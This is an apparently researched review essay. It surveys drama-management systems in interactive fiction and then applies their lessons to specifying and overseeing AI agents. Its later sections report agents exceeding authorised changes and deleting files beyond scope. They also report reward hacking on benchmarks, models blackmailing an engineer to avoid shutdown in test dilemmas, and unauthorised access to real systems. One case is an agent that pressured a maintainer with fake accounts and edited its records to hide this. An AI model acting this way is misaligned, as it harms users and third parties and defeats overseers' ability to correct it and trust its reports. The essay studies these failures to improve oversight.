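Some narrators protected the plot by erasing what the player had done. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message announcing that he was entering a hangar, and the narrator wrote that he had deleted it without sending it. In *Casino Royale*, Bond pointed out two suspects to security and both vanished, along with their car. Mimesis also made actions fail, but an author had made those failures plausible.

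Ma and colleagues suggest three causes. Language models have no separate record of the world and must reconstruct it from the conversation, their training doesn't directly penalise fluent contradictions, and they tend to give way when a player insists. The first is hard to reconcile with the design of the test. The narrator received an updated list of facts on every turn, so at least part of the problem seems to be how the model uses the record. In the managers that Clerc and colleagues compared, ordinary code, rather than the model, rejects any change to the world whose stated preconditions don't hold.

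### Checking the auditors

Because language models judged the results, the team repeated the test of GPT-4o-mini with three different auditors. They found factual contradictions at similar rates, in 60%, 64% and 67% of the stories. But their estimates of how much plot the narrator had covered ranged from 7.7% to 16.6%, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst of the six narrators. One auditor scored all six, so comparing them is reasonably fair, but the percentages themselves should be treated as rough.

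Human experts also reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini. They disputed only four, all borderline cases where an auditor had reported a factual contradiction, and found no errors in the other two categories. This is good evidence that the reported conflicts were real, but weaker evidence that the auditors caught every conflict, because an expert who reviews how a story ended may not notice a contradiction the auditors missed several turns earlier.

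### Better memory and friendlier players

The team then tried two changes that might have made the task easier. In one, GPT-4o-mini used HiAgent, a memory system that summarizes earlier parts of the interaction. In the other, the narrator had no extra memory, but the player cooperated and followed the story. GPT-5.4-mini audited these tests, so the first row differs slightly from GPT-4o-mini's results above.

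| Test | Average turns | Plot covered | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial player | 22.2 | 16.6% | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Adversarial player, with HiAgent | 30.1 | 15.7% | 59% | 4% | 38% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 21.5% | 56% | 9% | 18% |

With HiAgent, the narrator almost stopped breaking commitments, but it ignored the player in nearly three times as many stories. Ma and colleagues think the summaries kept the plot's obligations but lost the details of what the player had just done. Some increase was likely anyway, because a story that doesn't end with a broken commitment has more turns in which the narrator could ignore the player. But the rate per response also rose, from about 6 per 1,000 without HiAgent to 13 per 1,000 with it, so the memory system does seem to have made the narrator less attentive. This trade-off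 is familiar in drama management, where protecting the author's plot can reduce the player's influence.

Cooperative players helped more. Stories lasted twice as long, and 19 of the 100 reached the turn limit without a conflict, compared with 3 when the player was adversarial. But difficult players are only part of the problem, because the other 81 stories still ended in conflict. No story with a cooperative player reached all its goals, although two with an adversarial player did.

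The share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 18%. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because cooperative players do more that needs acknowledging. A simpler explanation is that the stories were longer, because the rate at which the narrator ignored the player fell from about 6 to 4 per 1,000 responses. Factual contradictions fell by more than half, from 27 to 12 per 1,000 responses, although the share of stories containing one fell only from 60% to 56%.

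Ma and colleagues see the same problem wherever an agent has to keep earlier commitments while dealing with new requests. Their main example is a coding agent, which must add requested features without silently breaking working functions, agreed interfaces, tests or safety requirements. They don't claim that NCP-Bench scores would predict how well an agent does this, since each field needs its own commitments and ways of checking them. Checking is also easier in software than in stories, because a coding agent can run a test to see whether a function still works, while NCP-Bench uses another language model to check whether Dallas has left the bridge.

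### Forcing the story forward

NCP-Bench's narrators were told to advance the plot, but there was no consequence if they didn't. In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that forces a stalled story to move. The user describes a mood or situation, and the model under test writes a story to suit it. For a user who feels stuck in a routine, the story might be about a burned-out worker who finds a map to a forgotten village. The user then plays through the story by choosing from a menu or typing freely.

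A pacing agent is meant to keep the story moving. Its prompts grow more insistent as a scene goes on. They start as gentle encouragement, require a new location, revelation or arrival after eight exchanges, and force a resolution after 14. The agent also checks for repeated choices, recycled phrases and nearly identical successive summaries. If the model still doesn't make the required change, the program alters the scene itself, for example by adding a revelation or raising the stakes. Dramamancer's fallback storylet does a similar job using material the author wrote, but this program can impose a plot turn that nobody planned.

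Nine models, several of them newer than those in NCP-Bench, each played through stories for eight fictional users. Three AI judges rated the results from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 3.90 for story quality and 3.86 for user experience, while GPT-5.4 scored 3.17 and 3.07. Claude Opus 4.6 came second on average, but its story scores ranged from 1.38 to 4.52 depending on the user. Sonnet was also one of the judges, which could have helped it, but 12 human participants who supplied their own situations also put Sonnet and Opus in the top two places. Their rankings of the other models differed noticeably from the judges'.

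The researchers also read 65 of the stories. Even the weak ones were usually grammatical and consistent from scene to scene, but they failed because the model lost track of what the user was resisting, avoided a painful subject, or turned the user's reluctance into progress too quickly. The easiest user was a blocked film composer, and the hardest was an exhausted new mother, for whom early reassurance could feel wrong.

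The pacing agent may be partly responsible. A rule that requires a resolution after 14 exchanges applies equally to a user who is stuck in a dull scene and one who isn't ready to leave a difficult one. To compare the models, Huang and colleagues used the same rules for each one, so we can't tell from the scores whether the forced changes helped.

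## What the cases share and where they differ

*Façade*'s drama manager and NARRA-GYM's pacing agent were built about 20 years apart, but both compare the story's progress with a schedule and correct it when it deviates. The table compares the main cases by how the author states the aim, what the manager can change, what information it needs, how it tends to fail and who tested it.

| Manager | How the author states the aim | What the manager changes | What it must know | Typical failure | Tested on |
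|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anchorhead* managers | A weighted score for whole stories | The world, characters' actions and the player's information | Which plot points can follow and how likely each is | Looks too short a way ahead, or forces a high-scoring story | Simulated players, and 22 people in a later version |
| *Façade* | Beats and a tension curve | Which scene the characters perform | The tension, and what the player's remark means | Misreads the remark | People, 8 to 35 per study |
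| Mimesis | A plan | The result of the player's action, or the rest of the plot | Every fact the plot depends on | Saves the plot in a way the player may notice | No player tests reported |
| Automated Story Director | A plan, key situations and ranked endings | The rest of the plot and characters' goals | Every fact the plot depends on | Repeats repairs until they seem absurd | People, informally |
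| Story graph pruning | Characters' goals and rules of preference | Characters' possible actions, before play | Every state the story can reach | Most stories are too large to compute | 20 people |
| Thespian | Example stories | Characters' goals, before play | How actions affect each goal | Characters behave oddly in new situations | Simulated players |
| FearNot! | Episodes with opening and closing conditions | The place, cast and goals of each episode | Whether a condition has come true | Can't tell whether the drama is any good | No separate test of the manager |
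| *The Crown* | Nothing written; a person decides | Characters' actions and the result of the player's | What the player wants | Misjudges the player's motives | 25 students |
| Dramamancer | Conditions and instructions in plain English | What the language model writes next, the scene and the cast | Whether a condition holds | Misjudges a condition, or meets an event nobody foresaw | No results reported |
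| NCP-Bench narrators | Facts, ordering rules and goals | Everything the player reads | What the story has established | Contradict the story or stall it | Simulated players |

Many of these failures began with something the author left out or underrated, such as the gardener's feelings in a plan or the player's choices in the *Anchorhead* formula. Unlike that formula, some systems help the author find such mistakes before release. Thespian reports when two example stories contradict each other, and *Façade*'s program measures how far the available beats fall short of the tension curve.

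The failures are hard to compare because the managers were tested in different ways, as the last column shows. A simulated player that picks plot points at random can't show whether people would resent a denier, and people who enjoy a scene may not notice that the manager chose it badly. Roberts and Isbell point out that players may rate a managed story no higher than an unmanaged one because the author's story was already satisfying, or because the tools didn't let the author express enough. Of the managers in the table, only those for *Anchorhead* and the pruned story graph were tested by having people play the same story with and without them. In the pruned graph's test, the characters in the version without the manager acted at random.

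Sorting the systems by how much the manager controls doesn't separate them clearly either. *A Review of Agency Architectures in Interactive Drama Systems* (Moallem and Raffe, 2020) placed 14 systems on a scale from central control to independent characters and found no trend over time. It classed *FearNot!* as decentralised and *Façade* as mostly centralised. But *FearNot!*'s facilitator chooses episodes much as *Façade*'s manager chooses beats, so the classification depends on whether one looks at events within a scene or at the order of the scenes.

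They also identified a kind of manager that researchers had hardly tried, one that changes the world but never instructs the characters. If the plot needs a character in the kitchen at five o'clock, this manager could cut the power so that he has to walk through the kitchen to reach the fuse box.

### Changing the rules

Thue and Bulitko, in *Procedural Game Adaptation* (2012), proposed a description that covers most of these systems. They define the manager's job as changing the rules by which a player's action leads to the next state of the game. If s is the current state, a is the player's action and P stands for the rules, then

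sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

After each action, the manager may replace P, the current set of rules, with another set that the designer has approved for that moment. In one example, the player is a girl who meets a wolf in the forest and decides to fight it. The manager infers that she likes combat and changes the rules so that giant spiders attack when she later explores the forest. Under the old rules, she would have met a traveller in need.

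Several techniques that looked unrelated turn out to be the same operation, as these examples illustrate.

| Technique | The player's action | Result under the old rules | Result under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | She asks the cook about lunch | The cook describes the menu | The cook adds that the gardener was up late |
| Permanent denier | She looks behind the bookcase | She finds a safe | She finds a bare wall |
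| Intervention in Mimesis | She shoots the gardener | He dies | The shot misses |
| Fallback storylet | She admires the roses yet again | Nothing happens | The gardener comes to find her |

*Generalized Experience Management* (Thue, 2015) applied this to all six kinds of action in Weyhrauch's manager for *Tea for Three*. A hint and a causer can be the same change, because each makes the player's next action lead to a state the manager has picked.

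The description also separates a manager into parts that researchers can compare. *A Structured Analysis of Experience Management Techniques* (Mori, Thue and Schiffel, 2019) compares the parts of *Façade*, Mimesis and two later systems. *Façade* and Mimesis both use preconditions to rule out unsuitable events, but *Façade* looks one beat ahead when choosing, while Mimesis works out its repairs in advance. Neither predicts what the player will do, although Mori and colleagues see nothing in either design that would prevent it. Prediction could let *Façade* look further ahead and save Mimesis from preparing for unlikely disruptions. The Automated Story Director had already used a simple player model for that second purpose. A later system, PAST, combined the Director's planner with a model of the player's preferred style of play, which shows that parts from different managers can work together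 in practice.

Managers still differ in what they change the rules to achieve. Thue and Bulitko's manager tries to maximise the player's reward, such as enjoyment, which it has to estimate from her behaviour. It never observes the real reward, so it can't detect a wrong estimate. A year later, *Implementation Cost and Efficiency for AI Experience Managers*, by Thue, Bulitko and Hamilton, let the designer supply any function to maximise, as Weyhrauch had. A program can calculate such a score exactly, but the score may not match what the author or the player wants.

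The description also treats some changes as equal even though players experience them very differently. A hint and a denier both alter what follows from an action, yet one *Anchorhead* player said he would play again only if there were no deniers. The description also covers only changes made during play, which excludes the pruned story graph and Thespian's fitted goals. Thue and Bulitko (2018), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Experience Management*, offered a broader view that treats any game and its manager as a single game. On that view, it matters less whether someone fixed the characters' behaviour before play or a program adjusted it during play, because the player sees only what her actions lead to.

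### Three managers for one story

A common description lets researchers run different managers on the same story and measure them in the same way. Clerc and colleagues, whose comparison of language-model managers included one with autonomous characters, did this in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*. The story was again *Little Red Riding Hood* with the player as the hunter. It is complete when Granny has her cake, but the author also wants one key scene, in which the hunter kills the wolf while Red or Granny is still in its belly. A hunter who kills the wolf too early skips that scene but can still finish the story.

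The first, permissive manager matched the player's proposal to a scripted action if it could, and otherwise invented one to fit. The second accepted only scripted actions and usually replaced anything else with an event of its own. The third did the same but also checked where an accepted action would lead, and blocked it if the story would get stuck. GPT-5 mini played the hunter in 100 runs with each manager.

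| Manager | Player's proposals accepted | Steps that were the manager's events | Stories with the key scene | Stories completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 49% | 33% | 42% | 41% |
| Scripted | 11% | 48% | 61% | 88% |
| Scripted, blocks dead ends | 19% | 83% | Not measured | Not measured |

The first two rows show the expected trade-off. The permissive manager accepted over four times as many proposals but completed fewer than half as many stories. The third manager is an exception, because it added a restriction and still accepted a larger share of proposals than the looser scripted manager. So increasing freedom or control doesn't always reduce the other. The researchers don't explain the result. Perhaps blocking dead ends kept the story in situations where the simulated player more often proposed something the script contained.

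The third manager's freedom had a different drawback, since five steps in six were events the player had not chosen. Someone playing this version would mostly watch, even though the manager accepted nearly a fifth of her proposals.

The third manager enforced the key scene and blocked any move into a dead end, so its last two scores were at their maximum by construction and the team didn't measure them. Measuring them would still have been worthwhile, because the manager checked only the next state, and Ware and colleagues found that the action that dooms a story can come many steps before the dead end.

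The figures for the scripted manager also seem inconsistent. If 48% of the steps were events, the other 52% were actions by the hunter. A manager that carried out only what the player proposed would then have accepted at least 52% of the proposals, but the reported figure is 11%. Either the manager often made the hunter do things the player had not proposed, which the paper's definitions allow, or the program counted the two quantities differently. In the first case, the manager took over the player's character, and neither measure would have detected it. The third manager's figures don't have this problem, but its lead of eight percentage points depends on the doubtful 11%.

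The player was also a language model, and the experiment used one small story. Clerc and colleagues present it as a demonstration of their method and say the next step is to test the measures with people. As in their other comparison, the acceptance rate does not measure what the accepted actions achieve.

### Why few commercial games use drama managers

Most game studios have not adopted this research. According to *Beyond Story Graphs*, standard practice is a story graph in which the author works out every path by hand, which takes so much work that the graphs stay small and nearly linear. Moallem and Raffe place Telltale's *The Walking Dead* at this end of their scale and *The Sims*, which has no scripted sequences and leaves its characters to interact, at the other. They suggest that studios found research systems too complex, too demanding to write for and too limited in market appeal.

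*Façade* shows how much work the writing takes. Arinbjarnar, Barber and Kudenko estimate in *A Critical Review of Interactive Drama Systems* that a player can go through it three to five times and still find something new. Each playthrough lasts 20 to 25 minutes, so three person-years of authoring produced between one and two hours of new drama. The authoring also requires unusual skills. Roberts and Isbell found little evidence that a typical author, who knows about stories but not about planning or optimisation, could use any of the systems they surveyed.

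A manager can save work compared with writing the same behaviour by hand. Thue, Bulitko and Hamilton compared two ways of building PaSSAGE, a manager that adapts a story to five styles of play. The designer's work grew in proportion to the number of player characteristics considered with PaSSAGE's own method, but exponentially with hand-written decision trees. The comparison doesn't cover a studio's option of using no manager at all.

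Managers are also hard to test. Comparing two of them by play-testing takes a long time, and when one does better, it may be unclear which component is responsible. Thue and colleagues add that a studio can't infer from success in a small test what the manager would cost in a full-sized game. According to Mori and colleagues, managers that learn from data behave less predictably and are more complicated to troubleshoot.

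The benefit is uncertain too. Experienced players of *Anchorhead* were less pleased with its manager than beginners were, and experienced players are a large part of the market for games. Biemer and Cooper, in *Evaluating the impact of MDP-based level assembly on player experience*, studied a related method that assembles levels to match a player's skill. In two games, an automatically generated adaptive system gave players a similar experience but not a better one. The study concerned difficulty rather than plot, so it is only indirect evidence about drama managers.

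A studio that uses a language model has less to write, but it can't read every line before players do. Garbe's *The Authorial Leverage Framework*, which draws on seven years of building dynamic narrative systems for game studios, is largely about keeping the amount of content manageable.

The best-known commercial success is the AI Director in *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a shooting game in which up to four players fight zombies together. The Director keeps an estimate of each player's "emotional intensity". This estimate rises when the player takes damage, collapses or gets pulled off a ledge, and when a zombie dies nearby. It falls when no enemies are close.

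Thue and Bulitko describe the resulting cycle. In the build-up phase, the Director adds zombies until the most stressed player's intensity passes a threshold, and then for another three to five seconds. It then stops adding them, although existing ones can still attack. Once the highest intensity among the players falls below a second, lower threshold, the Director waits 30 to 45 seconds and starts again. In their terms, it switches between two sets of rules, one that adds enemies and one that doesn't.

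This closely resembles *Façade*'s tension curve, but it largely avoids the three problems that Thue says limit managers in commercial games: new content is expensive, useful information about the player is hard to get without bothering her, and someone has to decide which experience suits which player. Zombies need no dialogue and can appear in almost any order. The game already records damage and deaths, and the designers had to choose only two thresholds and a few weights. A badly timed wave of zombies does little lasting harm, since no later scene depends on it. Critics admired the game, but their praise doesn't show how much of its appeal came from the Director.

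## Stating intent to AI agents: which lessons carry over

An AI agent that works in someone's mailbox or on a company's servers can do more lasting damage than the AI Director in *Left 4 Dead*, so the person who sets its task needs to specify more. Writers of interactive stories have tried many ways of telling a program what they want. Which of these methods apply to an AI agent depends on what role the agent would have in the story.

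### Character, player or manager

An agent resembles a fictional character to the company that trains it. Thespian fits a character's goals before play, and AI developers likewise train a model before anyone uses it. The developer's intent is then built into the agent, and the main worry is what the agent will do in situations the training didn't cover.

Language models suit this role better than most software because they learn from huge amounts of text, including fiction. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default in AI assistants, so developers don't have to instil it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treats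 such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what AIs usually do in stories. The comparison is limited, though, because Thespian's author could read a wolf's goals as two numbers and change either one, while nobody can look up a language model's goals that way.

An agent is more like a player to the person who gives it a task, because that person didn't write its actions and has to infer its aims from what it does. The person has to build their intent into the agent's surroundings: which tools it has, what it may change and what counts as finished. Mimesis handled players this way, using a list of facts that the rest of the plot depended on.

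But players have a claim to freedom that agents lack. A drama manager that keeps blocking the player spoils the experience it is meant to protect, whereas blocking an agent usually only wastes time or leaves a task unfinished. Much of the narrative paradox disappears, so restrictions that would annoy a player, such as permanent deniers, may be sensible for an agent.

An agent can also be in the drama manager's position, as a program with an objective and the power to change the world around it. The lesson from *Anchorhead* about badly weighted objectives applies to agents in this position, because in that case it was the manager that overstepped.

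### What the objective leaves out

The *Anchorhead* formula included the player's freedom but gave it too little weight. A request to an AI agent usually omits such considerations entirely, because people rarely list everything they want left alone.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the consequences in office work, using 201 tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed every change the user had authorised, and a program compared that list with the changes the agent made. In one task, the user wants a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent oversteps if it also comments on an internal ticket about the same fault. In another, the user wants to move a meeting, and the agent oversteps if it sends outside partners invitations the user didn't request.

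Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs scored as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. About three-quarters of these came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The agent should have asked which one, but the scoring counted the goal as met whatever it did, so the 12.8% figure is misleading. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

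A model's success rate was a poor predictor of this. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 7.5%. In a follow-up on 115 tasks, the researchers told three models to ask for confirmation. Violations fell by between 52% and 71%, and the rate of reaching the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An evaluation that records only task completion would show the lower success rate but not the drop in violations. As with the weight on "choices", somebody has to decide how much success to give up for restraint.

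Unauthorised changes aren't always harmful. When they are, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the result "harmful success" and notes that users may overlook the damage because the finished task reassures them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed about 550 incidents caused by coding agents. Systems stopped working properly in 75.1% of them, and data was lost in 31.1%. These figures show how bad such failures can be, but not how common they are, because the study collected only failures.

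Agents can also meet a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a written description of a program and tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. The leading agents all did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some of that gap may be ordinary error, since combining features is harder than building them separately, but the visible tests still didn't fully capture what the user wanted.

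Estimates of how often agents hack vary widely. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models differ, but the choice of tasks probably matters more. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking when the target was a set of competition mathematics problems, but found it in most runs when the target was a test of how well models call software functions. The models also hacked in different ways. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually looked up which test questions a model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The GPT models hacked rarely, mostly by repeating a run with different random seeds and keeping the best score.

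Similar things have happened outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around its browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed more serious incidents that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It named a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as one of the causes.

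Drama management only illustrates this lesson. The *Anchorhead* managers calculated each action from a formula, so the researchers could change one weight and see interventions fall from about 15 per story to 5. An AI agent at work has no such formula, and none of these tests varied what its developers had rewarded during training. The tests establish that agents often overstep and that asking for restraint helps but has drawbacks. They don't establish that a gap in the training objective causes the overstepping.

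### Training on reasons

Instead of listing forbidden actions, designers can give an agent goals that lead it to avoid them. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of doing this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. In others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

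The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the team generated thousands in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only responses in which the AI declined to act unethically. In another version, they prompted the model to be open, respect rules and defer to people while it wrote the responses, then removed that prompt before training. The model also declined in these responses, but was more likely to discuss why.

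In a very different dataset, the human faced the dilemma, such as a user who was tempted to break a rule for a good reason and asked for advice. The model drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think, behave and weigh conflicting aims. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

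| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI declines and discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises people in dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The AI did the right thing in both datasets, but misbehaviour fell much further when the responses also explained why. The last row shows that advising people isn't enough by itself, because the benefit depended almost entirely on the rewriting. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of better reasons.

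The model trained on the advice data also did best overall on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on near-copies of the test had improved the test score but not results on audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky, because a developer could lose the ability to detect a problem while most of it remained.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

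These results are encouraging, but Anthropic tested its own models, and most of the experiments used Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which both have successors. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards hacking. The best evidence for shaping goals therefore doesn't cover reward hacking, one of the most common ways agents defeat the purpose of a task.

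OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to shape a model with documents before its final training, with less favourable results. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. In tests closer to the documents, the bad examples had an effect, but it tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Anthropic may have had better results because its later training stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which would have reinforced what the documents taught, or because its documents described a particular character in detail.

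Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team is also at Anthropic, and the update came seven months after the favourable results. A July 2026 notice on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

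However, training aimed at a known fault can carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing benchmarks could already measure all ten faults, an advantage developers don't have with a fault nobody has noticed.

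Drama management is only a source of the idea here. Thespian could calculate each choice from stated goals. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed what a model read and observed what it did, without directly setting or measuring any goal. Their results support training on reasons as well as actions, which is similar but not identical to the Thespian approach.

### Riedl and Harrison's stories

Two researchers from this field, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, proposed teaching AI good behaviour through stories in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Riedl had worked on Mimesis and the Automated Story Director, and Harrison was one of the researchers behind the Stump Junkman experiment. In their example, an agent is sent to fetch medicine. If its only reward is for bringing the medicine home, robbing the pharmacy may be the quickest way to earn it.

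Their system, Quixote, started with ordinary people's short accounts of how such an errand normally goes. Software merged these into a plot graph, the same device that Bates had proposed for drama managers in 1990. Quixote then used the graph to reward a reinforcement learning agent for each expected step, such as waiting in line or paying. In a small simulated world, this made buying the medicine more rewarding than stealing it.

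Although the paper is about values, Quixote rewarded the agent for following a customary sequence of events. An agent trained this way would learn to queue at a pharmacy but not necessarily why queuing matters, so it might have no basis for deciding what to do in a situation that no story described. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the model to learn how a character makes decisions, so their stories narrate the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions.

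Riedl, Harrison and their collaborators later moved away from plot graphs. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), they trained a language model to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour using *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about a rude boy and a considerate one. They used the model's classifications to guide agents in text games. Large language models have since changed the problem, because they are trained on many stories before anyone teaches them values. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's bad behaviour came partly from science fiction, and they wrote new stories to counteract it.

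### Writing the limits down

Mimesis can protect the gardener only because its plan records that he must be alive for a later step. The equivalent for an AI agent is a written statement of what it may change, precise enough that somebody can check afterwards whether the agent kept to it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a statement affects what coding agents do. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

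The researchers prepared 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a block of text stating what the user had agreed to. They ran Claude Code on three models and counted the runs in which it did something outside the permitted scope.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

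The statement clearly helped in these scenarios, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. When the team repeated the MiniMax runs without the statement using another random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. They also built a larger set of 500 scenarios that varied the wording, the files, the distractions and how clearly the request stated its limits. In this larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

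The software around the model made a bigger difference. On the larger set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent program that stops to ask before continuing. Dramamancer similarly uses ordinary code, not the language model, to change scenes.

Stating a rule in an agent's instructions often isn't enough to make the agent follow it. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were told to ask about ambiguous requests, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods didn't reliably reduce reward hacking. In the 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Reward hacking emerged and spread among them even though every agent's instructions ended with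 a ban on bypassing tests and told it to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't finish.

Drama management offers some direct evidence of how AI agents treat a record of facts. The narrators in NCP-Bench were the same kind of language models that run these agents, and they often contradicted the facts they had been given. The older planners show why a record is useful, but they can't show how a language model would treat one, because they could act only through their symbolic description of the world.

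A rule that the agent ignores can still help the overseer. The lists of authorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* let a program identify which change broke which limit, without using another language model as a judge. This worked because the tasks were narrow. A program can check whether an email went to the wrong person more easily than whether an answer respects a principle in a constitution.

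Developers use a constitution mainly to shape the model, and checking behaviour against it takes judgement. Kutasov and colleagues were concerned that a model might learn to recite the document without acting on it. They found that models that remembered it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, so the knowledge seems to have had some influence. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

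According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026) of Anthropic's October incident report, Anthropic thinks it could have prevented some of the incidents by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Most of the incidents reportedly occurred when Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic expects people to keep giving agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automated filters.

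People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators who hadn't helped write *Task Success Is Not Enough* reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but reached no clear majority on some others. The researchers had classed 13 requests as ambiguous, but the annotators thought the agent needed to ask a question about only 10 of them. An agent that asked about the other three would have seemed overcautious to the annotators, even though it was following its instructions.

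## Watching and correcting AI agents: where the comparison holds and breaks

A drama manager can look up anything in its story's small world, change whatever the player hasn't seen and often work out what the characters will do next. A mistake usually means a worse story. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how much harder it can be to oversee AI agents.

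In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. As was standard at the time, the agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

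### What an overseer can see

Mimesis checked every command before the game carried it out, but AISI had no similar check on its agents. The unauthorised activity went on from 25 to 28 July, and the security team discovered it only because general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

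A full record helps only if someone finds the part that matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

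The pruned story graph also had millions of states, but the program had worked through all of them before anyone played, whereas a search of transcripts can only find what has already happened.

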